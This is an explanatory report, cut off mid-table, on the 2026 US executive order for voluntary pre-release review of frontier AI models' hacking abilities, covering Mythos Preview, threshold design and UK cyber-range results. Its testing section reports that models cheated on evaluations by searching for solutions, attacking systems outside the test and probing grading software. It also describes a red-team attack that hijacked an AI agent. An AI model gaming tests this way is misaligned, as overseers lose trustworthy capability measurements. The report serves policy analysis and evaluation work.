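# Voluntary Government Review of Frontier AI Models and the AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse

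## How voluntary review of AI models came about, and what the 2026 order says

Since June 2026, the United States government has asked the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to let federal agencies examine some of those systems before other outside organisations receive them. Companies may refuse. The request is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and it concerns only the ability of AI models to break into computers. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, now named Gold Eagle, through which government and industry would find, check and fix software flaws. Voluntary testing began about three years before the order.

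### Flaws, fixes and the models that find them

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given time. The models discussed here write text and computer code, and with the right tools they can run programs and act on the results.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for example to crash a machine, steal data or take control. An exploit is the working method or code that uses the flaw to do damage. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects only machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's makers do not know about it and so have had zero days to repair it.

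*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical flaw in FFmpeg, a code library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The programmers had used the number 65,535 to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so that number never comes up by chance. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that one real slice gets the reserved number. The program then treats empty space as a neighbouring block, writes data outside its proper memory and crashes. Reviewers and automated testing tools had missed the flaw for sixteen years before Carlini and his colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic found it by running a model over the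 code.

Attackers and defenders look for software flaws in the same way. They read the code, guess where an assumption fails and feed the program an input that proves the guess. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker writes an exploit. Carlini and colleagues found that the improvements that made their model better at patching also made it better at attacking. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as happened with fuzzers (tools that feed a program random input until something breaks), but they say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. This forecast comes from a company with a product to sell. Still, if the same model helps both sides, much depends on who gets it first, and most of the American policy addresses that question.

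### Voluntary testing from 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would put their models through internal and external security testing before release. The promise had no enforcement mechanism. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to the law firm Linklaters.

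The agreements that lasted date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The report points out two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests, and they left out other frontier developers.

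Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a remark that Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes as typical of the administration's first year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name, but leading developers kept sending it models to test. On 5 May 2026 the department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

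CAISI's limits began to matter once the worry became hacking. Kahn (2026) notes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information, or the knowledge of advanced cyber methods that parts of the security establishment have. This helps explain why the 2026 order gives the central decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, and leaves the Commerce Department a consulting role.

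### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, under *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would also get access.

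The tests behind that decision were simple. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, told the model in about a paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They ran separate copies of the model on different files, starting with the most promising, and had a final copy weed out trivial reports. This method found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced dozens of findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

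The results on exploits were more alarming. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Nobody had trained the model specifically to do this, and the researchers attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers' models would gain the same ability as they improve in those areas.

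These are Anthropic's reports on its own model. Over 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch in April, so the company withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of documents that will let outsiders confirm later that it already had them. The claim of thousands of serious flaws is partly extrapolated from 198 reports that outside contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Some support had come from outside Anthropic by late May. Kahn reports that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had each tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos.

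Mythos quickly affected policy in Washington. In early May, Axios reported that the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest models. Two months earlier the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but officials were now drafting guidance to let agencies use its models anyway. Mythos was probably not the whole cause. One of the sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a related plan, for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that government bodies use, was in the works before the model appeared. But it seems unlikely that the plan to review models before their release to others would have taken that form, or developed so quickly, without Mythos.

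### The order that Trump did not sign in May

Officials disagreed from the start about how far to go. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that new models should go through a process and be proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so the comparison implied licensing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Kahn, citing the *Washington Post*, also describes a turf dispute in which the Commerce Department tried to keep its lead on model testing while the intelligence agencies sought to take it over.

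The resulting draft was mild. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), which draws on a leaked copy, notes that the draft already contained a sentence ruling out mandatory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying in.

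Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken since the previous evening with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was his White House AI adviser until March. Semafor adds that opponents of the order found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Nearly everything known about these conversations comes from unnamed sources, several of whom had taken a side.

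Sacks objected that a voluntary review would work as a licence in practice. Companies would feel unable to refuse, releases would slow down, and a later president could easily make the procedure compulsory. Tech Policy Press reports that he still objected after the drafters added the sentence against licensing. It also quotes an adviser from the president's science and technology council, who argued that Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months whatever American companies did, so the sensible response was to harden American systems. People in the industry raised narrower complaints. One doubted that the Treasury had any expertise in software flaws, and asked whether a company that had lent its model to Washington for 90 days could still share it with allied governments for their own tests.

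Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led much of the response to Mythos, was on the other side, along with officials who wanted the government to see dangerous models early. The two law professors, Frazier and Rozenshtein, make the best public case for this view. They concede that the 90 days are a real drawback, since a company that takes part releases its models later than one that stays out. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who counted six models released within three months, which would have left reviewers with a queue. They would accept the delays because they consider the cyber threat from frontier models serious enough to justify them. They add that officials still get access with the order cancelled, but through back channels and on terms set case by case.

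Events in the spring support them on this point. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies when no order was in force. Sacks feared that a written procedure would lead to informal control, but informal control existed before the procedure did. This does not answer his other worry, about what a future administration might do with a review system once one exists.

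### The order of 2 June, clause by clause

Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had revived the proposal. A source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks had secured the shorter 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary, against colleagues who wanted it mandatory. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the language against licensing. The May draft already included that language, so any success they had on it probably came earlier. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) compares the May draft with the signed order and finds them nearly identical. The one change it identifies is the cut in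 the window from 90 days to 30.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up three pages in the Federal Register. Section 1 states its purpose, and the rest mostly assigns tasks to agencies, with deadlines 30 or 60 days after signature. The Congressional Research Service calculates these deadlines as 2 July and 1 August 2026.

| Clause | Who must act | Task | Due |
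|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Put the cyber defence of national security systems first | 2 July |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Do the same for the department's own systems | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue binding directives for civilian federal networks; widen access to AI-based defensive tools | 2 July |
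| 2(d) | Treasury Secretary, consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 2 July |
| 2(e) | Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | 2 July |
| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop a classified benchmark and a threshold for "covered" models | 1 August |
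| 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design the voluntary framework with developers | 1 August |
| 4 | Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime | None |

Section 2 mainly deals with the government's own cybersecurity, which even opponents of the May draft wanted to improve. Two parts extend beyond the government. Under 2(c), CISA is to help states, local governments and critical infrastructure operators, down to small banks, utilities and rural hospitals, get defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Under 2(d), the clearinghouse is to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help prioritize the release of patches. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the choice of the Treasury to lead the clearinghouse as a sign of concern for banks, and probably also of Bessent's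 personal involvement.

The review of models is in section 3. Under 3(a), the agencies must build a classified benchmark to test what a model can do in cyber operations, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. Trump set no figure in the order, and the agencies are to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

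Under the framework described in Section 3(b), a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. Finally, it could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", the outside organisations that receive the model early in order to secure important systems. All three steps are optional, and the text contains no penalty for declining. The text also sets out no step after the 30 days. It does not call for a published finding, and this section gives the government no power to delay a release.

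Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause governs only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' powers under other laws unchanged. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet released with the order, gives the clause its own paragraph and repeats Wiles's line about winners and losers almost word for word.

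In section 4, Trump tells prosecutors to give priority to existing laws on identity fraud, unauthorised access to computers and wire fraud when the offender uses AI, including when someone uses an AI agent to take data unlawfully. The section creates no new offence. Section 5 says that the order depends on money Congress has already appropriated and gives nobody a right to sue.

### Thirty days before what?

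Many news reports, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Order After Debate Over Its Reach* (2026), said that the government would see models up to 30 days before their public release. Under the order, access instead runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Lennett quotes the same words from the May draft, so the phrase was not a last-minute mistake.

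The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners with no plan for a general release. If the window were counted back from public release, such a model would never come up for review. Under the actual wording, the government would have had its review period before Apple, Google and the other partners received the model. A public launch might follow weeks or months later, or not at all. The word "other" also suggests that the drafters counted the government as one of the trusted partners, and the first to get access.

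The order's text leaves two points open. "Up to" sets a maximum, so a developer that handed over a model for three days would still be within the terms. The order also does not address a developer that skips the partner stage and releases its model directly to the public. The unpublished framework may deal with both.

### Later steps, June to December 2026

- **5 June:** Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI by national security agencies, as the Congressional Research Service records.
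- **14 July:** The administration announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle.
- **3 August:** A White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- **10 September:** The White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
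- **29 September:** Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.
- **4 October:** Trump named Jay Clayton to head a federal AI task force.
- **16 October:** NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents; National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives CAISI's new name, CAISSI.
- **10 November:** Two members of Congress introduced a bill for mandatory reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
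- **3 December:** Companies in the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

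## Deciding which models to review

Review before release helps only if officials can identify the models that need it. Trump based that choice on a classified test and a threshold that officials had not yet set. Other governments select models in different ways, and every method misses something.

### Compute, scores or a demonstrated attack

Laws most often define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*. Biden's 2023 order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵, a tenth as much. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the legal research institute LawAI, says compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before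 training starts and others can verify it.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer can arrange its training to stay under the threshold, or add dangerous skills afterwards through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that uses little compute. A compute threshold is also too broad for a scheme concerned only with hacking, because it covers every large model regardless of its hacking ability.

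California's legislators ran into both problems with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to LawAI, an early version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, to include small but capable models, any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the performance criterion and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which protected developers of cheap models.

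Officials can also measure the ability itself. One way is a benchmark, which is a fixed, scored set of tasks. A benchmark can include dozens of short tasks, and testers can repeat each one cheaply, so the score is fairly stable. But short tasks test skills one at a time, and an intruder has to combine them. A demonstrated attack, in which the model must break into a test network from start to finish, is closer to the harm that officials fear. It is slow and expensive to repeat, and it could miss a model that is excellent at finding zero-days but fails to complete a long operation. Both tests require a trained model.

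Biden's order also defined dangerous models by their capabilities, which included "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching those capabilities. Trump's order does not address whether a model with such safeguards still counts. This matters because a model that refuses hacking requests may score close to zero on tests of hacking ability until someone finds a way around the refusals.

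Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the problem by covering large developers instead of particular models. A company would then know, without any test, whether it was covered. But this approach would miss a small company that built a dangerous model, for instance by adapting someone else's.

### The route under the order

Trump chose to select models for review by their capability. When a developer asks, the agencies run their classified benchmark on its model, and the Director of the NSA decides whether the model qualifies for review. The Director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the War Department. The White House text does not include the Commerce Department in this list, although the department has a role in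 designing the benchmark.

One sentence in that text is ambiguous. The agencies are to "determine the threshold" for covered models, and "such a determination" is left to the NSA Director. "Determination" could mean the threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and argues that no outsider could catch the Director's mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MITRE assess the models first.

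The order also has no procedure for a developer that never asks. Officials could presumably test its model once it was on sale, but they would have lost the chance to see it before anyone else.

Officials described the framework to companies on 4 August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People briefed on the meetings said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. If they are right, the framework is narrower than the order in one respect, because the order does not distinguish between closed and open models. It may also be wider, since a national security risk need not involve hacking. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center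 for Security and Emerging Technology, called finding a clear way to classify models one of the main difficulties ahead for regulators.

David Sacks gave a more specific reading in a post on X after the signing, quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. He wrote that the framework should apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to "incremental version numbers of existing models". Sacks was outside the government by then, and the phrase "step-change" does not appear in the order.

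His reading would spare developers a review for every minor update, but it leaves open what the change is measured against. Suppose one company releases a model far better at hacking than anything before it, and a second company matches it a month later. The second company's model would be a step-change from its own previous model but no advance over the best model already available, even though it could do just as much damage. A developer could also pass any fixed level of danger through a series of small improvements, none of which would count as a step-change.

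### A simulated network in Britain

The American benchmark is secret, so the best public information about such testing comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which uses two kinds of cyber test. In "capture-the-flag" tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a "cyber range", the model attacks a whole simulated network.

The institute's range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes 32 steps across four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines. The model can reach the network but has no passwords, so it has to survey the machines, find flaws, steal login details, and use them to move from one machine to the next until it controls everything. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

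In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview failed on the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office-computer part of that network, so the failure gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment.

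In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The second Mythos result is a problem for any rule based on version numbers, because the model's scores rose while its name stayed the same. It also gives officials a reason to test models as late as they can. According to Axios, officials at the August meetings encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.

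All these attacks took place under easy conditions. The ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

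### What ten runs can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, which makes a threshold based on that rate hard to apply. Suppose the secret rule covered any model able to complete The Last Ones at least half the time. (Nobody outside the government knows whether the rule resembles this.) Mythos Preview's first result, 3 of 10, seems to fall below the threshold and its second, 6 of 10, above it, but neither is enough to establish whether the model's true success rate is at least half.

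A 95 per cent confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with the test results. If a model completes three of ten runs, the lower end is the success rate at which it would complete three or more only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would complete three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the model has the same chance of success in each.

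| Model and test | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Every interval contains 50 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would complete three or fewer of ten runs in about 17 per cent of such tests, and six or more in about 38 per cent. Officials who tested the same model twice could therefore easily get results on opposite sides of the threshold.

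Small differences in score mean little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's score as 2 of 10, from the institute's first announcement, while the institute's later post gives 3 of 10. The two figures are compatible. Even the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints could be luck. If they were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes at least that unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

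More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. Even 60 completions in 100 attempts would give an interval from just under 50 per cent to 70 per cent, which barely fails to clear the 50 per cent line. At 100 million tokens per attempt, those 100 attempts could use ten billion tokens for one model on one range.

Officials could learn more from the same runs by counting the steps each model completes. A count of full completions treats a model that fails at step 30 the same as one that fails at step 5, though they differ a great deal. Officials could also set the threshold at a single completion. One success proves that the model can complete the task, whatever its average, while a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 31 per cent. Even a low rate can matter, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 90 per cent chance of at least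 one success in 22 tries, though a real attacker's failures might set off alarms.

### Hidden ability and outgrown tests

Tests can also understate what a model can do because testers stop it too early or give it poor tools. Repeating the test does not remove this error, which is called under-elicitation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the AI Security Institute, examined how far it distorts results by testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They let the models use far more tokens than such tests usually allow. When its working memory filled up, a model wrote a summary and carried on. It could also submit another answer after a failure.

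Larger token budgets raised cyber scores substantially, and newer models scored higher with the extra tokens than older ones did. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so their results are a minimum that a determined attacker might well beat. But in the cyber tests, the models received clear feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, which an attacker may not always get.

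They recommend reporting performance as a curve across budgets instead of a single score. A classified threshold would also have to specify a budget, because a model that completes the range half the time with 10 million tokens is more capable than one that needs 100 million. The low end of the curve suggests what criminals with little money could do, and the high end what a foreign intelligence service could do. Officials have to decide which of these threats worries them more.

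Tests also become too easy as models improve. The AI Security Institute estimates how long an expert would take to complete each of a set of shorter cyber tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. By February 2026 the institute estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend by a wide margin.

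The institute could not say precisely by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. It did so under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which the institute had kept low to make results comparable across models. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that the calculation no longer works. A threshold on such a test would still separate Mythos Preview from the models of 2025, but it could not distinguish Mythos Preview from a more capable model.

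The institute is building harder ranges with active defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from other researchers, already includes some defences of this kind. In its tests, frontier systems broke into real web applications, made progress inside networks modelled on corporate ones, and adapted their attack code to get past the defences on individual machines. But the researchers judged that the systems were "not yet reliable autonomous attackers". They also warned that their scoring may undercount partial progress, or attacks that succeed by routes the designers had not foreseen.

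So the threshold has to change with the tests. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task that a model can handle grows almost sixfold in a year. If officials kept the threshold at the level of Mythos Preview in April 2026, most new models from the leading developers would probably cross it soon, and the agencies would have to review them all. If they kept raising it to match the best model, they would exempt systems as capable as those that had alarmed them a year earlier. That is reasonable only if defenders have fixed the relevant flaws in the meantime, or if the ability has become so common that reviewing one more model adds little.

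In comments to a California working group, LawAI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and says it expects rules to go out of date by default. Some models above a threshold turn out to be harmless, and some below it become dangerous, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The June order tells agencies to "maintain" their benchmark as well as develop it. Because the threshold is classified and appears in no regulation, officials can probably change it quickly, but developers may not learn of the change.

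### Should the threshold be secret?

Secrecy has some advantages. A developer that knows the tasks can train a model to do well on everything except those tasks, or to fall just short of the threshold. LawAI cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A published test would also show foreign governments which attacks the NSA considers dangerous and which ones it does not check for. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, argues that the real use of the review is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That head start could help the government's own offensive cyber work, which it would want to keep secret anyway.

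The burden falls mainly on developers. De Mooy argues that a company should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in the Daily Signal cites Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the George W. Bush administration, as saying that nobody has a great understanding of what will put a model "in the penalty box". Large developers can ask officials, and several have attended meetings at the White House. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports complaints from developers with less access. A company that submits several models will also learn from the answers roughly what kinds of models the government wants to review, which gives it an advantage over newcomers.

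Outsiders cannot check the threshold either. If the agencies gave models too few tokens, or treated 3 of 10 as safely below 50 per cent, no independent statistician could point it out. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security company Finite State, has a different objection. He told Federal News Network that classified benchmarking and the other restrictions would delay these models from reaching the defenders who could use them.

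De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the United States has published the key lengths and processor speeds that trigger its rules on encryption and computer hardware, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. In the same way, it could publish a rough screen, based on compute or a list of capabilities, and keep the detailed tests secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whose view is close to this, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

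The compromise seems better than complete secrecy. The British institute already publishes the number of steps, the token budget and the results for The Last Ones, which lets outsiders calculate how uncertain the results are. Gaming is also less of a worry in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that wants to avoid review can decline to take part. It would be a more serious worry if refusing put the developer at a disadvantage. The government had not adopted the compromise by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered among the things that outsiders could not establish.

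### Open-weight models

According to several accounts, the first version of the framework leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to these models. Two participants in the August meeting told Gao that the government would not test them for the time being. Mitchell adds that officials are considering whether to include them later. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may work for companies with an interest in the outcome.

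The simplest argument for excluding open models is that they are less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that they do not yet match the best American closed models. Citizen Digital's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* gives competition with China as the likely motive. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot release open models, and the US government has no obvious way to review those before release. A review that slowed only Meta and Nvidia might push users towards the Chinese models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also argue that open models increase competition and help defenders, who can run them on their own machines and adapt them.

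The first argument does not really support an exemption, however, because a capability threshold would already leave out open models that are too weak to matter. A separate exemption would affect only open models strong enough to meet the threshold, and those are the ones for which a review before release would be most useful. A company can withdraw a closed model or restrict who uses it, but it cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded, and users can remove any safeguards it built in.

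That case may arise soon. In July the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap on its cyber tests since 2025, though it cautioned that the trend does not show whether they will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Axios, the framework rules out any reading that would restrict open models "once they've been released". Officials may therefore be able to ask to see an open model before its release without contradicting that clause. They would first have to drop "closed-source" from the definition of a covered model.

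## Getting access to a model and testing it in 30 days

The White House text does not describe any tests that officials would run during their 30 days with a covered model. Any such detail would be in the unpublished framework. Semafor reported in August, hours before companies saw the framework, that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the best guide to a review is the current practice of CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the steps below follow.

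### From the agreement to the retest

Before testing starts, the developer and the government have to agree on legal terms covering who may use the unreleased model, what those users may record, and what happens to the records afterwards. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, advises developers to insist on legal and technical protection before they hand anything over. It mentions that information could escape through public disclosure requests or foreign espionage. When Trump signed the order, officials had not yet defined how its protections for confidential information would work, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

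The two sides also agree on the kind of access testers will get, and the next part compares the options. Testers then need a sandbox (a closed-off computer system where the model can run) and a target inside it for the model to attack. Building the target can take longer than the whole review. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier starting position than UK AISI intended.

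Automated tests come next. Besides its simulated networks, UK AISI has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Software sets each task and scores the result, but people still have to check how the model got there, because a model that looks up the answer can get the same score as one that works it out. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Common methods were searching online for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the evaluation software for answers, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

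Specialists then look for problems that no fixed task covers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case involving ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. CAISI's team found two new flaws in it, and at first considered them useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, which an automated test would probably not have done, the team combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into.

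Finally, the testers report to the developer, which can retrain the model, add a filter or accept the risk. A retest has to include both new attacks and the old ones, because the developer may have blocked the reported example without fixing the weakness behind it. If the developer has retrained the model, the testers should also repeat some of the capability tests. The June order does not require the agencies to share their assessments, so the developer may not receive a report.

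### What each kind of access can show

*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, which the think tank IAPS submitted during the Biden administration, recommends that outside testers get "sufficient access, independence, expertise, and resources". How much access they need depends on what they want to find out.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains unclear | Main risk |
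|---|---|---|---|
| Public-style interface, safeguards on | Whether an ordinary user could get dangerous help | Whether a model that refuses could have done the task | Little more than in normal use |
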